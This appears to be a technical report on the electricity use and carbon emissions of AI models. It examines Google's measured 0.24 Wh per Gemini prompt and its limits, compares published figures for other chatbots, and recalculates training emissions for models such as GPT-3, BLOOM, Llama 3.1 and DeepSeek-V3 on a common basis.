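For Qwen3.5 on Ironwood at a known speed per user, the energy estimate has an error of about 40%. Most of that comes from the power figure, which could be 30% off, and the rest comes from idle time and the split between reading and writing. If the speed per user is unknown, the short answer could use anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.7 Wh.

Estimates for commercial models are more uncertain because developers rarely disclose the number of active parameters, and outsiders cannot test the models on their own chips. Answer lengths also vary widely. In the ordinary queries that Oviedo and colleagues simulated, the middle half of answers ranged from 129 to 618 tokens, which alone changes the energy almost fivefold. Google's measured median of 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt lies within the range for the short answer on Ironwood, but the range is so wide that this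 is only a weak test of the method.

The most useful number a company could publish is the average number of answers per chip-hour for a named model and TPU version, counting every hour the chips were assigned to that model. It would replace separate assumptions about batch size, software, answer length and idle machines. For example, at 5,000 answers per chip-hour, an Ironwood chip drawing the fleet mean of 745 watts would use 745 × 1.09 ÷ 5,000, or 0.16 Wh per answer. The main remaining error would be the 30% uncertainty in the chip's power.

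## What Google measured for Gemini prompts

Google can meter its own machines, so it can estimate serving energy with few of the assumptions that outsiders need. In an August 2025 study, Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. No other provider has published such a detailed measurement for a commercial chatbot.

### From power readings to energy per prompt

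Elsworth and colleagues metered whole serving machines, including the host tray and the trays of AI chips, which Google calls accelerators. They counted every model that serves Gemini, even supporting models that classify prompts, rank answers or choose which model should respond. Their method, outlined earlier, combines each machine's power readings with the time Google assigned it to a model:

total energy = machine power × time assigned to the model × PUE

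overhead = machine power × time assigned to the model × (PUE − 1)

idle energy = power when idle × idle time

active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy

Google added up the results for all machines and hours and split the active energy between host and accelerators in proportion to the power of their trays. It then divided each part by the number of prompts in the same period, which was always at least a day long.

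The table below applies these steps to a hypothetical machine, with values chosen to match Google's result. The machine serves one model for 24 hours and answers 218,000 prompts. It draws an average of 2,000 watts over the 24 hours, in a datacentre with a PUE of 1.09. It is idle for five of those hours, drawing 1,000 watts, and its accelerators use 70% of the power it draws when active.

| Component | Invented machine (kWh per day) | Invented machine (Wh per prompt) | Google's result (Wh per prompt) | Google's share |
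|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 30.1 | 0.138 | 0.14 | 58% |
| Active host | 12.9 | 0.059 | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 5.0 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Datacentre overhead | 4.3 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 52.3 | 0.240 | 0.24 | 100% |

Google's real machines were probably idle for a similar share of the time. If an idle TPU machine draws a little under half as much power as a working one, machines that used 10% of the energy while idle were idle for about a fifth of their assigned hours.

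The study excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's datacentres. It also excludes the network inside them, whose energy use Elsworth and colleagues consider negligible for a text prompt, although they give no number. The energy left out is probably small, since the optical links in a TPU v4 supercomputer use less than 3% of its power.

The median prompt used about 0.22 Wh, excluding datacentre overhead. At the fleet's average system power, that would mean roughly 660 prompts per chip-hour on TPU v5e, 1,240 on v6e or 2,470 on v5p. Google does not publish this rate, and Elsworth and colleagues do not disclose which chips served the median prompt.

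### The 1.72 multiplier and the narrower boundary

Total energy is 1.72 times the energy used by the active accelerators. Researchers who have measured only the accelerators can estimate the total for a production service by multiplying by this factor. Journalists at MIT Technology Review earlier doubled GPU energy for the same purpose.

The factor applies to readings from whole accelerator trays, which contain other parts besides the chips, so it would be too low for a reading from the chips alone. The fleet averages given earlier imply that a chip-only figure needs to be multiplied by about 1.8 for v5p and 2.4 for v5e to cover the host and datacentre overhead.

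Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a lower figure, 0.10 Wh, to imitate earlier benchmarks. It includes only the energy used by active accelerators in the 10% of datacentres that used the least energy per prompt. They chose those datacentres because the busy machines there resemble the fully loaded chips in a benchmark.

Google uses the 2.4-fold gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh to argue for a standard measurement boundary, but the boundary explains only about half of the gap. The lower figure leaves out the host, idle machines and overhead, which used another 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 Wh in the most efficient datacentres. Including them would raise the figure for those datacentres to 0.17 Wh. The rest of the gap comes from choosing the most efficient datacentres.

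### How Google calculates the median

To calculate the median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by their average energy per prompt, from lowest to highest, and counted prompts up the list until they reached the halfway point. The published median is the average for the model that served that middle prompt, not the energy of the prompt itself.

Suppose a light model serves 30% of prompts at an average of 0.10 Wh, a standard model serves 40% at 0.24 Wh, and a reasoning model serves 30% at 2 Wh. The middle prompt goes to the standard model, so the median is 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.73 Wh, three times as high. If the reasoning model's average rose to 10 Wh, the mean would rise to 3.1 Wh and the median would stay the same. If prompts shifted from the standard model to the light model until the light model served 51% of all prompts, the median would drop to 0.10 Wh,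 although neither model had become more efficient.

The method can also make the published figure too high for a typical prompt. The middle model's longest prompts raise its average, so most of the prompts it serves may use less than 0.24 Wh.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts, either very long ones or ones sent to models with little traffic, use a disproportionate amount of energy. These outliers vary a lot over time and would dominate a mean. The median is therefore a good measure of a typical user's prompt, but calculating total energy use requires the mean. Multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by the number of Gemini prompts would leave out most of the energy used by the outliers.

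In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) simulated the use of language models at Australian universities. The most energy-intensive 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical energy figure for a query by the number of prompts people typed underestimated the total by a factor of 3.4, partly because of these heavy requests and partly because software agents turned one prompt into several calls to a model. The factor rose to about 15 in a scenario for 2030 with many more agents.

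These factors depend on the mix of tasks, which Garland and Heneghan had to assume. Ordinary chat made up only 20% to 40% of the requests that people sent in their simulation, and they modelled GPUs instead of TPUs. Gemini's users may send a larger share of short questions, so 3.4 can't be used to correct Google's figure. It still shows why a newspaper comparison they criticise, between 100 chatbot questions and heating a burrito, needs a mean instead of a median.

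### Long prompts, images and video

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Crownhart (2025), for *In a first, Google has released data*, that asking Gemini for a detailed synopsis of dozens of books uses a lot of energy. Prompts to reasoning models also use a lot. The study includes text prompts like these, but they hardly affect the median.

Google's measurement leaves out images and video. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the image generator Stable Diffusion XL used nearly as much energy per image as a smartphone charge. A charge takes about 12 Wh, as much as 50 median Gemini prompts. The study is old and did not involve Google's models or chips, so it only suggests that image requests need a separate estimate.

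The study also excludes other Google products that use Gemini models. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, lists the AI answers in Google Search and the service that lets other companies' software use Gemini. He also points out that the study never precisely defines a prompt. A search summary may need far less computation than a chat answer, and a coding agent's request far more, so 0.24 Wh is a poor estimate for either.

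### Carbon emissions per prompt

Google reports emissions of 0.03 g of CO2e per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied 0.24 Wh per prompt by the company's market-based carbon factor for 2024, which credits its clean-energy purchases, and got 0.023 g. They then added 0.010 g, mostly for manufacturing the machines. The table repeats the calculation with the other carbon factors given earlier.

| Accounting method | Factor (g CO2e per kWh) | Electricity (g per prompt) | With manufacturing (g per prompt) |
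|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based, 2024 | 94 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Market-based, 2025 | 65 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Hourly matched, 2025 | about 200 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Location-based, 2024 | 345 | 0.083 | 0.093 |

The electricity for a median prompt caused about 0.08 g of emissions based on the local grid mix, 3.7 times the market-based amount. Google used 2024 emission factors because it publishes them once a year and the 2025 factors did not exist yet.

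Manufacturing makes up about 30% of the market-based emissions total. This is consistent with the energy figure, because the life-cycle data for five TPU versions would give a share of 26% to 34% at the same carbon factor.

Elsworth and colleagues give two different emissions figures for the narrower boundary, 0.01 g in their text and 0.02 g in a table. The table includes 0.016 g for electricity, which matches the emissions from 0.17 Wh at 94 g per kilowatt-hour. That 0.016 g therefore seems to cover all the equipment in the most efficient datacentres, while the 0.10 Wh beside it covers only the accelerators.

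### The 33-fold fall in a year

Google reports that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024, which implies about 8 Wh per prompt in May 2024. A widely quoted 2023 estimate for ChatGPT was 3 Wh. Later analysts considered that estimate too high, but it is less than half the implied figure for Gemini.

Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. Multiplied together, these give about 32, which leaves almost no reduction to attribute to newer chips unless Google counted part of their effect under models. The model improvements they describe include mixture-of-experts designs, shorter number formats and speculative decoding. They also include distillation, which Google used to make its smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models.

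Smaller models also allow larger batches without slowing the replies. Elsworth and colleagues do not break down the factor of 23 by technique.

Part of the fall may be due to a different model serving the median prompt. If Google moved much of its traffic from a large model to a small one, the median would fall abruptly when the small model's share passed 50%. That would still save energy, and Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, report that response quality improved over the year. But a 33-fold fall in the median does not mean that any one model became 33 times more efficient, or that the mean fell as much.

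Emissions per prompt fell 44-fold under Google's market-based method. The extra reduction came from the drop in its market-based carbon factor described earlier. With location-based factors, emissions from electricity fell about 35-fold.

Google's total greenhouse gas emissions grew despite these savings. Axios reports an 18% rise in 2025, the largest annual increase the company has reported, mainly from manufacturing AI hardware. The per-prompt figures are not enough to calculate how much of this growth came from Gemini, because Google has not published the number of prompts.

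### Objections and replies

Researchers who measure AI energy use generally welcomed the study. Jae-Won Chung, one of the leaders of the ML.ENERGY benchmark, told Crownhart that it was the most comprehensive analysis so far. His colleague Mosharaf Chowdhury said it showed the value of industry input to research on AI and energy. Crownhart notes that usually only companies can produce such estimates, because outsiders lack the scale and the internal data. Most of the criticism concerns what Google left out.

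**Market-based emissions.** Google follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's market-based rules and argues that its clean energy purchases reduce the emissions from its electricity. Mytton accepts this approach for an average over a worldwide fleet, but he also wants location-based figures, partly because omitting them makes it easy to accuse Google of hiding emissions. Elsworth and colleagues give the location-based emission factor, so readers can convert the result themselves. Comparing the headline figure of 0.03 g with a location-based figure for another company's model is still misleading.

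Google did not publish the mean, percentiles or token counts for Gemini prompts. Its reason for rejecting the mean does not rule out publishing more of the distribution. Mytton suggests adding energy per token and percentiles, which would show how much energy the heaviest prompts use. Token counts would also let readers compare Gemini with models that write longer or shorter answers. Crownhart identifies the missing number of daily queries as another major gap. Multiplying that number by the mean would give Gemini's total daily energy use.

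**Off-site water.** Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers only cooling at its datacentres, as Elsworth and colleagues state. Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water consumption, objected that it leaves out the water that power stations use. He also criticised Google for comparing its figure with his own estimates, which include that water. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, agrees that the comparison was misleading but argues that the missing amount is small. At the US average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating 0.24 Wh uses 1.1 millilitres, which brings the total to about 1.3. (Masley rounds the energy up to 0.3 Wh and gets 1.6.) The 1.3 millilitre total is five times Google's figure but less than a tenth of Ren's US average of 16.9 millilitres for an older model. Mukherjee repeated the objection about power stations in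 November 2026, in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

Elsworth and colleagues limited the study to serving and left training to future work. For a service with billions of prompts a day, training probably adds less energy per prompt than serving does. The earlier example with 2.5 billion daily answers supports this, but it is only suggestive for Gemini because Google has published neither the training energy nor the number of prompts.

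**Nobody outside Google can check the data.** Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in a footnote that no third party has verified the results. Crownhart adds that Google still decides what to share and when. Sasha Luccioni, an AI and climate researcher, welcomed the study but told Crownhart that it does not replace a standard energy rating for AI models. The energy and manufacturing figures agree, which is some evidence that the calculation is sound, but both depend on Google's records of machine time and prompts. Outside estimates for similar services are also a few tenths of a watt-hour, which makes a large error in the median unlikely, but they cannot be used to check the 33-fold fall.

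Another objection is that a figure for a single prompt distracts from the total. The Decoder calls Google's comparison with nine seconds of television "classic PR", because the environmental impact comes from billions of prompts. Dean told Crownhart that the aim was to inform users about their own use, and that they "shouldn't have major concerns" about it. Both positions fit the data, since one person's chat prompts can use little energy while the service as a whole uses a great deal.

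### Figures for other chatbots

The published figures for other chatbots are close to Google's but measure different things. Sam Altman wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, whereas Google's figure is a median. If some queries use far more energy than most, the mean is well above the median, so ChatGPT's median query could use less energy than Gemini's. Altman did not say whether OpenAI had measured or estimated the figure.

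Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. It assumed about 100 billion active parameters, NVIDIA H100 GPUs and an answer of 500 tokens. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide by Ostrovsky updated in July 2026, gives a newer Epoch AI figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The newer figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the increase does not mean that chatbots have become less efficient.

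| Service or model | Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Apps, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | average of the model serving the middle prompt | metered machines, with idle time and overhead |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | average query | not explained |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | 0.3 Wh | typical query with 500 output tokens | estimate from operations |
| Large models on H100 GPUs | 0.31 Wh | median simulated query | published speeds, with overhead but no spare machines |
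| Free chatbots, July 2026 | 0.6 Wh | 100-word message | estimate, with a share of development |
| Mistral Large 2, July 2025 | 1.14 g CO2e | answer of 400 tokens | life-cycle assessment |

The simulated median of 0.31 Wh comes from Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft. It excludes their factor of 1.31 for running a large service, which would raise the median to about 0.41 Wh. Half of their simulated queries would then use between 0.21 and 0.79 Wh, a range that still includes Google's figure.

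The French company Mistral AI, working with the French environmental agency and the consulting firm Carbone 4, calculated that one answer from its assistant, Le Chat, adds 1.14 g of CO2e, but it did not publish the energy used. That is about 35 times Google's market-based figure and 12 times the location-based figure with manufacturing. The remaining gap could reflect a less efficient model, a longer answer, older machines or a wider measurement boundary. Without Mistral's energy figure and the carbon intensity of its electricity, nobody can tell how much each contributes.

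### Disclosures in 2026

No major provider appears to have published a new measurement of energy per prompt in 2026. Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* found in March that only OpenAI and Google had given specific figures, and that Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Apple and Microsoft's Copilot had given none. The available disclosures that Garland and Heneghan listed in November all dated from 2025.

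Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the 33-fold and 44-fold reductions, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. Google's published highlights of the report don't include an updated figure per prompt. OpenAI revised its page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025) in June, but the page still cites "independent analysis" for ChatGPT's energy use.

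Outsiders have tried to fill the gap, especially for agents. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290 Wh), roughly 600 times Google's median for Gemini.

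The token counts come from the agent's logs and are exact, but the energy per token is an assumption. About 96% of the tokens were previously processed text that the model read from its cache. Hausfather assumed that each cached token used a tenth as much energy as a new input token, based on Anthropic's prices. The agent example in the previous section assumed that cached tokens used no energy, which is one reason its result was much lower. Hausfather also describes himself as a heavier user than most.

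Sustainable AI Group launched a more general method, CLEER, in September 2026. It measures open models on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and estimates the closed model's energy per token from theirs. The *CLEER Dashboard* uses a boundary much like Google's, which includes the host, idle capacity, cooling and manufacturing.

Its default settings do not suit Google's data centers because they assume a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. For the same energy use at the machines, the estimated electricity emissions are about 2.5 times what they would be with Google's average PUE and location-based emission factor. Users can change both settings, and should do so when estimating a model on TPUs.

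## Comparison with published estimates for larger models

Published training emissions for larger models range from 25 tons of CO2e for BLOOM to 20,400 for Mistral Large 2. Most of these models were trained on GPUs, and their developers used different power values, boundaries and carbon factors, so the totals are weak evidence of which model used more energy.

The figures in the table below come from several sources. Patterson and colleagues calculated the footprint of GPT-3. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) covers an open model from the BigScience research project and compares it with Meta's OPT and DeepMind's Gopher. Meta's model cards cover Llama, DeepSeek's technical report gives chip time for DeepSeek-V3, and Mistral AI's life-cycle study covers Mistral Large 2. Rottenberg and colleagues quote an outside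 estimate of GPT-4's energy use and emissions. Epoch AI has estimated operation counts for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Chip time or operations | Power per chip | Carbon factor (g/kWh) | What the total covers | Energy (MWh) | tCO2e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.5 million V100-hours | 330 W, with host | 429, US average | machines and overhead | 1,287 | 552 | measured power and speed, inferred hours |
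| Gopher | 3.8 million TPU v3-hours | 283 W, with host | 330, hourly matched | machines and overhead | 1,066 before overhead | 380 | average power of similar models |
| OPT | 0.8 million A100-hours | 400 W, design power | 231 | GPUs only | 324 | 75 | inferred from hours |
| BLOOM | 1.08 million A100-hours | 400 W, design power | 57, French grid | GPUs only; the larger total adds the cluster and manufacturing | 433 | 24.7 or 50.5 | inferred from hours, partly measured |
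| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million H100-hours | 700 W, design power | 414 (derived), location-based | GPUs, perhaps with overhead | 21,600 (derived) | 8,930 | inferred from hours |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 7.4 million H100-hours | 700 W, design power | 387 (derived), location-based | GPUs, perhaps with overhead | 5,170 (derived) | 1,999 | inferred from hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million H800-hours | – | – | – | – | – | chip time only |
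| Mistral Large 2 | – | – | – | training, serving and manufacturing | – | 20,400 | life-cycle study |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 operations (est.) | – | 429 (derived) | – | 7,200 | 3,088 | outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 operations (est.) | see below | 350 (assumed) | machines and overhead | 470,000 (est.) | 160,000 (est.) | outside estimate |

None of the totals comes from a meter that ran throughout training. GPT-3's is the closest to a direct measurement, because OpenAI measured the power and speed of its machines.

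### How Patterson and colleagues assembled GPT-3's figure

As described earlier, Patterson and colleagues worked out GPT-3's chip time from two figures that OpenAI supplied, the number of operations and the speed of its V100 GPUs. OpenAI also told them that each GPU drew 330 watts, including its share of the machine, and that the datacentre had a PUE of 1.10. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
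|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (24.6 × 10^12 × 3,600) | 3.55 million GPU-hours |
| Energy at the machines | × 330 watts | 1,170 MWh |
| Energy with datacentre overhead | × 1.10 | 1,287 MWh |
| Emissions | × 0.429 tCO2e per MWh | 552 tCO2e |

The energy figure is good, but it leaves out restarts and repeated work because the hours come from an operation count.

The emissions figure of 552 tons is much less reliable. GPT-3 ran in a Microsoft datacentre, and Patterson and colleagues used the average US carbon intensity for 2020 because they had no figure for the site. The US grids in Google Cloud's table range from 98 to 579 g per kilowatt-hour, so the same 1,287 MWh could produce anywhere from 126 to 745 tons. That range is too wide to justify quoting the estimate to three digits.

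### BLOOM's two totals

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, almost the same as GPT-3's 175 billion. It trained for 118 days on 384 A100 GPUs at a French public supercomputer. Luccioni and colleagues could not track power for the whole run, so they multiplied 1,082,990 GPU-hours by the A100's design power of 400 watts. That gives 433 MWh, or 24.7 tons of CO2 equivalent on the French grid.

Luccioni and colleagues also measured the cluster in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109, for a total of 200. They used the first two numbers to add 257 MWh and 14.6 tons for everything besides computation. Manufacturing the servers and GPUs added another 11.2 tons, bringing the total to 50.5 tons.

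This sum counts some electricity twice. The design power of the 384 GPUs, 154 kilowatts, already includes what they draw when idle, and the 64 kilowatts for idle servers includes it again. The sum's two parts imply an average of 245 kilowatts, but the whole cluster drew 200 when measured. At 200 kilowatts, the run would have used about 564 MWh instead of 690. Electricity would then account for 32 tons instead of 39, and the total would be about 43 tons.

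The grid's carbon intensity affects the estimate far more than this correction does. Meta's paper on the first Llama models recalculated BLOOM's emissions with a PUE of 1.1 and a US average of 385 g per kilowatt-hour, and got 183 tons, more than seven times the 24.7 tons that Luccioni and colleagues calculated from the same GPU-hours.

BLOOM provides another measure of development work. All of the BigScience project's experiments and models used 1,163 MWh on the same GPU-only basis, and the final run was 37% of that. The rest was 1.7 times the energy of the final run, well above the 50% to 100% suggested earlier. Part of it trained smaller models that the project also released, so a strict count for BLOOM would exclude that part. OPT's developers estimated that experiments roughly doubled their model's footprint.

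### Mixed methods in the BLOOM comparison

The comparison table in the BLOOM study has become a standard reference, and Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce it. They warn that the field has no standard method, and the table supports this.

The 1,287 MWh estimate for GPT-3 includes the hosts and the datacentre overhead. The figures for BLOOM and OPT include only the GPUs, assumed to run at their design power. The 1,066 MWh estimate for Gopher includes the hosts but not the datacentre overhead.

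The estimates also use different kinds of carbon factor. Gopher's 330 g equals the hourly matched value that Patterson and colleagues give for Google's Georgia datacentre in October 2020, when the local grid average was 403 g. If Gopher trained there at about that time, its location-based emissions would be about 464 tons instead of 380. The estimates for the other three models use grid averages or a company's own figure.

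The table also slightly understates OPT's emissions. It lists 70 tons, but 324 MWh at 231 g per kilowatt-hour comes to 75 tons, the total that OPT's developers published.

### Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral

Meta publishes GPU-hours for its Llama models, so outsiders can redo its calculations. According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta assumed for the first three generations that GPUs draw 100% of their maximum power throughout training. It used the US average carbon intensity for Llama 1, did not specify one for Llama 2, and used a regional one for Llama 3. The Llama 2 totals imply a carbon intensity of 0.38 kg per kilowatt-hour, so Meta may have kept the US average.

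Assuming full power overstates a GPU's power draw. Morrison and colleagues logged the power of H100s while training OLMo 2 7B and found an average of just over 600 watts per GPU during active training, out of a maximum of 700. Power dropped to just over 100 watts whenever the machines saved a copy of the model.

But Meta's figure of 700 watts leaves out the host. Multiplying 600 watts by the earlier factor of 1.74, which covers the rest of the server and other computing equipment, gives about 1,040 watts per GPU. Llama 3.1 405B would then have used roughly 32,000 MWh at the machines, about 50% more than the 21,600 MWh implied by the model card. The 1.74 is a general factor, and the true power could easily be 15% higher or lower.

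The same model card reports market-based emissions of zero because Meta matches its electricity use with renewable energy. A reader could therefore cite the model card for either 8,930 tons or zero emissions from the same training run.

DeepSeek did not publish energy or emissions figures for DeepSeek-V3, but it reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At 1,040 watts per GPU, that is about 2,900 MWh, a little less than PaLM's machines used. DeepSeek states in its report that the hours cover the final training and exclude earlier research and experiments.

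Mistral Large 2 cannot be compared with the other models because its 20,400 tons cover training, serving and a share of manufacturing, while GPT-3's 552 tons cover a single training run. Mistral AI did not publish the energy use or a breakdown of the emissions. The period is also unclear, because the company dates the total to January 2025, "after 18 months of usage", but released the model only in July 2024.

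### Outside estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4

OpenAI has published no training figures for GPT-4. Rottenberg and colleagues quote an estimate of 7,200 MWh and 3,088 tons of emissions, or 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour. This is the US average that Patterson and colleagues had used for GPT-3, so the emissions figure contains no information about where GPT-4 was trained. Clark repeats an unconfirmed energy figure of over 50 GWh, about seven times as high.

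An operation count helps to choose between these estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and press reports say that OpenAI used A100s. An A100 running at peak speed and design power would use 0.36 kWh per exaFLOP, not counting the host or overhead. The lower estimate of 7,200 MWh implies 0.34 kWh per exaFLOP, which would require every GPU to run slightly faster than its peak for the whole run, so either that estimate is too low or the operation count is too high.

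Measurements from the cluster that trained BLOOM give a more realistic rate for A100s, about 1.4 kWh per exaFLOP including overhead. At that rate, training GPT-4 would have used 29 GWh. The figure of 50 GWh is possible if GPT-4's chips ran at a lower share of their peak speed than BLOOM's did.

The estimate for Grok 4 is even more uncertain. Training it took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, which would use about 470 GWh at the energy per operation estimated for Llama 3.1 405B. But the operation count comes from outside the company, and xAI devoted much of the computation to reinforcement learning, which uses the chips differently. xAI has also run gas turbines at its datacentre in Memphis, so the grid's average carbon intensity may not apply to its electricity.

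### A common footing

The next table compares seven models using the same whole-machine power basis, a PUE of 1.10 and a carbon intensity of 350 g per kilowatt-hour. Operation counts for T5 and GPT-3 come from Patterson and colleagues. The others follow the rule of six operations per active parameter per training token, with 366 billion tokens for BLOOM, 300 billion for Gopher, 780 billion for PaLM, 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 and 15.6 trillion for Llama.

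| Model | Chip | ExaFLOPs | kWh per exaFLOP at the machines | Energy with overhead (MWh) | tCO2e, common footing | tCO2e, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | TPU v3 | 40,500 | 1.89 | 84 | 29 | 46.7 |
| GPT-3 | V100 | 314,000 | 3.73 | 1,287 | 450 | 552 |
| BLOOM | A100 | 387,000 | 1.26 | 537 | 188 | 24.7 or 50.5 |
| Gopher | TPU v3 | 504,000 | 2.12 | 1,170 | 410 | 380 |
| PaLM | TPU v4 | 2,530,000 | 1.26 | 3,500 | 1,220 | 240 to 270 |
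| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 3,290,000 | 0.89 (est.) | 3,200 | 1,120 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 37,900,000 | 0.85 (est.) | 35,400 | 12,400 | 8,930 |

GPT-3's published emissions are 22 times the lower total published for BLOOM, but the ratio is 2.4 when both are calculated on the same basis. PaLM's published emissions are lower than GPT-3's, but on the same basis they are 2.7 times as high.

The two values for H100-class chips depend on the estimate of 1,040 watts. OLMo 2 13B provides a partial check, because Morrison and colleagues metered the GPUs used to train it. The same factor of 1.74 gives 0.8 to 0.9 kWh per exaFLOP for that run, depending on whether the published 230 MWh includes datacentre overhead.

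### Size, hardware and accounting

The ratio of two models' published emissions is the product of three factors. The first two reflect differences in the number of operations and in the energy the machines use per operation, which depends on the chips and how well the software uses them. The third reflects differences in location, datacentre overhead, measurement boundary and accounting method.

| Comparison | Ratio of published emissions | Operations | Energy per operation | Place, boundary and accounting |
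|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ÷ T5 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3 ÷ Gopher | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM ÷ Gopher | 0.065 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B ÷ PaLM | 35 | 15 | 0.67 | 3.5 |

Size explains most of the gap in emissions between GPT-3 and T5, and between Llama 3.1 405B and PaLM, though differences in carbon accounting multiply the second gap by another 3.5. The PaLM figure used here, 254 tons, is based on hourly matched electricity in Oklahoma, while Llama's uses a local grid average. Llama's narrower measurement boundary offsets part of this difference. For BLOOM and Gopher, the third factor, carbon emitted per unit of electricity, is by far the largest, mainly because BLOOM was trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear.

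Size here has to mean the number of training operations, because parameter count alone is a poor guide to emissions. Morrison and colleagues list training emissions of 31 tons for Llama 2 7B and 420 tons for Llama 3.1 8B, nearly 14 times as much. Meta trained the later model on 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, 671 billion in total, but it uses only 37 billion for each token, so its training took less than a tenth of the operations.

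GPT-3 used twice as much energy per operation as T5, mostly because its V100 chips ran further below their peak speed than T5's TPU v3 chips. The two chips have almost the same peak speed, 125 and 123 trillion operations per second. When Patterson and colleagues divide peak speed by design power, the V100 is more efficient by a factor of 1.5. In their measurements, TPU v3 was more efficient by a factor of 2.0, because T5's chips reached 37% of their peak and GPT-3's only 20%, while their power differed by just 6%. Speed in practice depends on the network between chips, the software and the model as well as the chip, so the hardware factor does not establish a permanent advantage for TPUs.

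The difference disappears in the next generation of chips, where BLOOM on A100s and PaLM on TPU v4 both used 1.26 kWh per exaFLOP. The match is partly a coincidence, since BLOOM's machine figure leaves out the network and PaLM's hours include downtime. Other runs on TPU v4 used less energy per exaFLOP. For example, the standard Transformer that So and colleagues trained used 0.9 kWh, including overhead. There are too few runs on either kind of chip to support a general rule that training on TPUs uses less energy than training on GPUs of the same age.

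The H100 chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B needed less than a quarter of the energy per operation of the older V100s used to train GPT-3. But training Llama 3.1 405B took 121 times as many operations, so it used about 28 times as much energy.

### A run of 10^26 operations on Ironwood

Developers of the newest models seldom publish chip time, so outsiders usually start by guessing the number of operations. 10^26 operations is a convenient example because some AI laws use it as a threshold for regulating models. It is 318 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

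Huang and Patterson give 195 g of CO2e per exaFLOP for electricity on Ironwood, based on the local grid. The run's 10^26 operations are 100 million exaFLOPs, so it would emit 19,500 tons. Dividing by Google's 2024 carbon factor of 345 g per kilowatt-hour gives an energy use of about 56 GWh, which already includes cooling and other overhead.

| Accounting method | Factor (g/kWh) | Emissions from electricity (tCO2e) |
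|---|---|---|
| Location-based, 2024 | 345 | 19,500 |
| Hourly matched, 2025 | about 200 | 11,300 |
| Market-based, 2024 | 94 | 5,300 |
| Market-based, 2025 | 65 | 3,700 |

Manufacturing would add about 1,700 tons whichever method is used. With the latest market-based factor, that is nearly a third of the total.

The fleet rate probably overstates the energy use of a well-run training job, for the reasons given earlier. At 40% of Ironwood's 16-bit peak, the run would need 30 million chip-hours, or 136 days on a full pod of 9,216 chips. At 930 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.10, it would use 31 GWh. If the operation count is correct, 31 to 56 GWh is a reasonable range for the final run.

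The estimate for the run would be much higher if it were extrapolated from an older model's energy per operation. It would be 410 GWh using GPT-3's figure and 93 GWh using Llama 3.1 405B's. The Llama comparison is not a fair test of TPUs against GPUs either, because the H100 GPU is about three years older than the Ironwood TPU.

For scale, 56 GWh is 0.13% of the electricity Google used in 2025. Patterson and colleagues made the same comparison for GPT-3, whose training energy equalled 0.01% of Google's use in 2019. A single run of this size would take a larger share than GPT-3's did, even though Google's consumption has more than tripled since 2019.

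### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the models below that level include some that set new performance benchmarks, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

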